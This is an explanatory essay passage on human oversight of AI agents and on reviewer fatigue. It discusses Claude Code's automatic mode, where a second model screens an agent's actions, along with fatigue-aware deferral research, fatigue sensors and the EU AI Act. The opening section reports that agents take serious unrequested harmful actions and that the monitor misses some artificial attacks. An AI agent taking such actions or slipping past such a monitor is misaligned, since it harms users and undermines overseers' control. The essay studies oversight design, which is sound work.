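Automated checks can handle many of the remaining decisions. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second AI model looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks one, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action.

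The main evidence for this approach is its 89% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, compared with 13.6% for people. Serious unrequested harm was also rarer with the automated check in the flagged real sessions that Anthropic examined, at 2.4% compared with 6.3% under manual approval. This difference is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier projects. The automated check still let some serious harm through, and in a separate test with artificial attacks, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

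These results show that software can replace many approvals. Anthropic did not test whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, and users' greater willingness to reject plans is only weak evidence that they do.

Screening commands with an automated check should help somewhat because a larger share of the commands a person reviews will be dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands and 10 are dangerous. The check flags 9 of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. A person who reviews only the flagged commands sees about 109 instead of 10,000, and about one in 12 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Refusing a command is then much more likely to prevent harm, so she should need less evidence to refuse one.

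However, nobody sees the one in ten dangerous commands that the automated check misses. The lack of human review may not be a great loss, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of these commands. An expert working on her own project might have caught more.

When reviewers no longer see routine commands, it also becomes harder for them to learn what is normal, which they need to know to recognise something odd. A new developer who sees only flagged commands may never find out which folders her company's programs usually change. An experienced one may lose track of a project she used to follow step by step. Like the accountant who hands over invoice entry, she may also have to concentrate more in every hour if only difficult cases reach her.

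A company could partly address this by sending her a random sample of the routine commands that the check allowed. A sample of one in 50 would give her about 200 more commands to review. This would keep her familiar with ordinary work and might reveal mistakes that the check makes often. But the sample would have only a 2% chance of including the one dangerous command in the example, so a company should treat it as practice and not as a safeguard.

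### Sharing cases according to fatigue

One proposed approach, *learning to defer*, trains software to decide which cases an AI system should answer and which should go to a human expert. Most versions assume that the expert is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the expert's accuracy change with the number of cases they have already handled.

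They call this number the workload, ρ, and her accuracy at that workload w(ρ). Each case she receives adds one to ρ, while cases that go to the AI add nothing. Her error rate is 1 − w(ρ). Accuracy rises at first as she warms up, then follows a falling S-shaped curve:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − m)])

Here w_peak is her best accuracy, w_base is the level it eventually falls towards, m is the workload at which it has fallen halfway to that level, and k is how sharply it falls.

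Consider an invented example, leaving out the warm-up. A radiologist's accuracy falls from about 95% towards 65%, with m = 50 and k = 0.1:

| Scans already read, ρ | Accuracy, w(ρ) | Error rate, 1 − w(ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 6% |
| 30 | 91% | 9% |
| 50 | 80% | 20% |
| 70 | 69% | 31% |

An AI system reads 90% of fairly hard scans correctly and 75% of very hard ones. Fifty fairly hard scans arrive first, followed by fifty very hard ones. If the AI reads all 100, it gets 82.5 right on average.

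Suppose the software gives each scan to whichever of them is more accurate at that moment. The radiologist reads the first 34, until her accuracy falls to the AI's 90%. She then reads 23 of the very hard ones before she drops below 75%, and the AI does the rest. Together they get about 85.5 right. If the software instead gives all the fairly hard scans to the AI and saves her for the very hard ones, they get just over 90 right. She is only slightly better than the AI at the early scans, and reading them would tire her before the scans where she could help most.

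Zhang and colleagues look for such plans by modeling the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each choice affects later ones. The software learns by trial and error to get as many answers right as possible while keeping the person's share of cases within set limits.

They compared it with four existing methods on four collections of images. On the collection with 100 kinds of object, its accuracy, averaged over different divisions of the work, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative. On the other three collections, its advantage was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

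The tests used a simulated expert rather than real people. The simulated expert gave the right answer with probability w(ρ) and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from an older study in which mammogram readers' detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but they applied it to a simulated expert looking at images of colon tissue. The results show that the method works if people tire as the formula describes, but the tests did not check whether people tire that way.

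The size of the benefit also depends on how quickly people tire. When the researchers trained the methods for an expert whose accuracy stayed above 80%, their method beat the best alternative by only 0.8 percentage points. The advantage was 5 points for an expert whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. That decline is much steeper than any in the experiments on long mental work. Boksem's volunteers still caught about 80% of the targets after three hours. Their task was different, but the benefit for real reviewers would probably be closer to 0.8 points than to 5.

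The simulation also assumes that every case is equally tiring, that the expert never recovers during a session, and that she is as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones. An employer would need many cases with known answers to estimate how an expert's accuracy actually falls as she tires, and would end up with a record of how quickly this happens to each employee.

A more basic problem for oversight is that once the radiologist is tired, the software gives even very hard scans to the AI, and nobody checks the result. That makes sense if the only aim is to get as many correct answers as possible. But if her job is to catch the AI's mistakes, a hospital might do better to keep those scans for a colleague or for the next morning, provided the patients can wait.

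### Detecting fatigue with sensors

If employers could measure fatigue directly, they could offer breaks only to people who need them. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues, 2026) reviews three ways to measure it in pilots. Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's electrical activity, infrared light shone through the skull can measure oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface, and cameras can track blinks, pupils and gaze. None of these methods has yet led to a workable monitoring system for everyday flying.

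Electrical recordings show some promise. In one experiment, a slow rhythm grew stronger up to 20 seconds before people made an error. But many of the signals linked to fatigue also appear under stress, high workload or drowsiness, and movement and electrical noise in a cockpit distort them. Infrared measurements are less sensitive to such noise, but their findings conflict. Blood oxygen in parts of the brain rose during some long simulated drives and fell in other tasks, and a 90-minute flight simulation showed no consistent trend.

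Eye tracking is the least intrusive way to detect fatigue. Tired people generally blink more and have smaller pupils, although some studies found the opposite. Hamann and colleagues mention a webcam system that recognised signs of fatigue, such as yawning, with over 96% accuracy, but detecting that someone can no longer judge a command is much harder.

Even a system that detected impairment with 96% accuracy would raise many false alarms, and reviewers would soon ignore its warnings. Suppose it checks reviewers 1,000 times, and they are impaired on 50 of those occasions. It detects 48 of them but also flags 38 of the 950 occasions when the reviewer is fine, so 44% of its warnings are wrong.

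Hamann and colleagues expect calibration to be necessary for each pilot, perhaps often, because pilots differ so much. Electrodes and infrared sensors require a tight cap or headband, which becomes uncomfortable over a long flight. Recording brain activity or eye movements also gives employers sensitive information about staff, so the review lists data protection and ethics among the unsolved problems.

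Sensors may work better when combined with other information. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) found that the best predictions combined bodily measurements with facts such as how people had slept or their driving experience. In a driving simulator, data on ordinary driving behaviour could replace some of the sensors.

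Employers could similarly look for signs of fatigue in how reviewers work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. This requires no cap, but it is still surveillance, and the signs are ambiguous. In Buser's airport study, screeners sped up during a session even when their hit rate stayed steady. A manager who judged fatigue by speed alone would have sent many of them on unnecessary breaks.

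### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively, for example by noticing anomalies and overriding the system. It mentions automation bias, but not fatigue, breaks or how long a person may oversee a system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about how companies design systems, whereas fatigue depends largely on shifts, staffing and the number of cases per person. A regulator could argue that oversight by an exhausted person is not effective, but a company could equally argue that it complies if its system has a stop button and warns people not to rely on it too much.

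These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

European rules on baggage screening are much more specific and limit sessions to 20 minutes. A single limit for everyone who oversees AI would be hard to justify, since even among baggage screeners the effect of longer sessions depended on how fast the images appeared.
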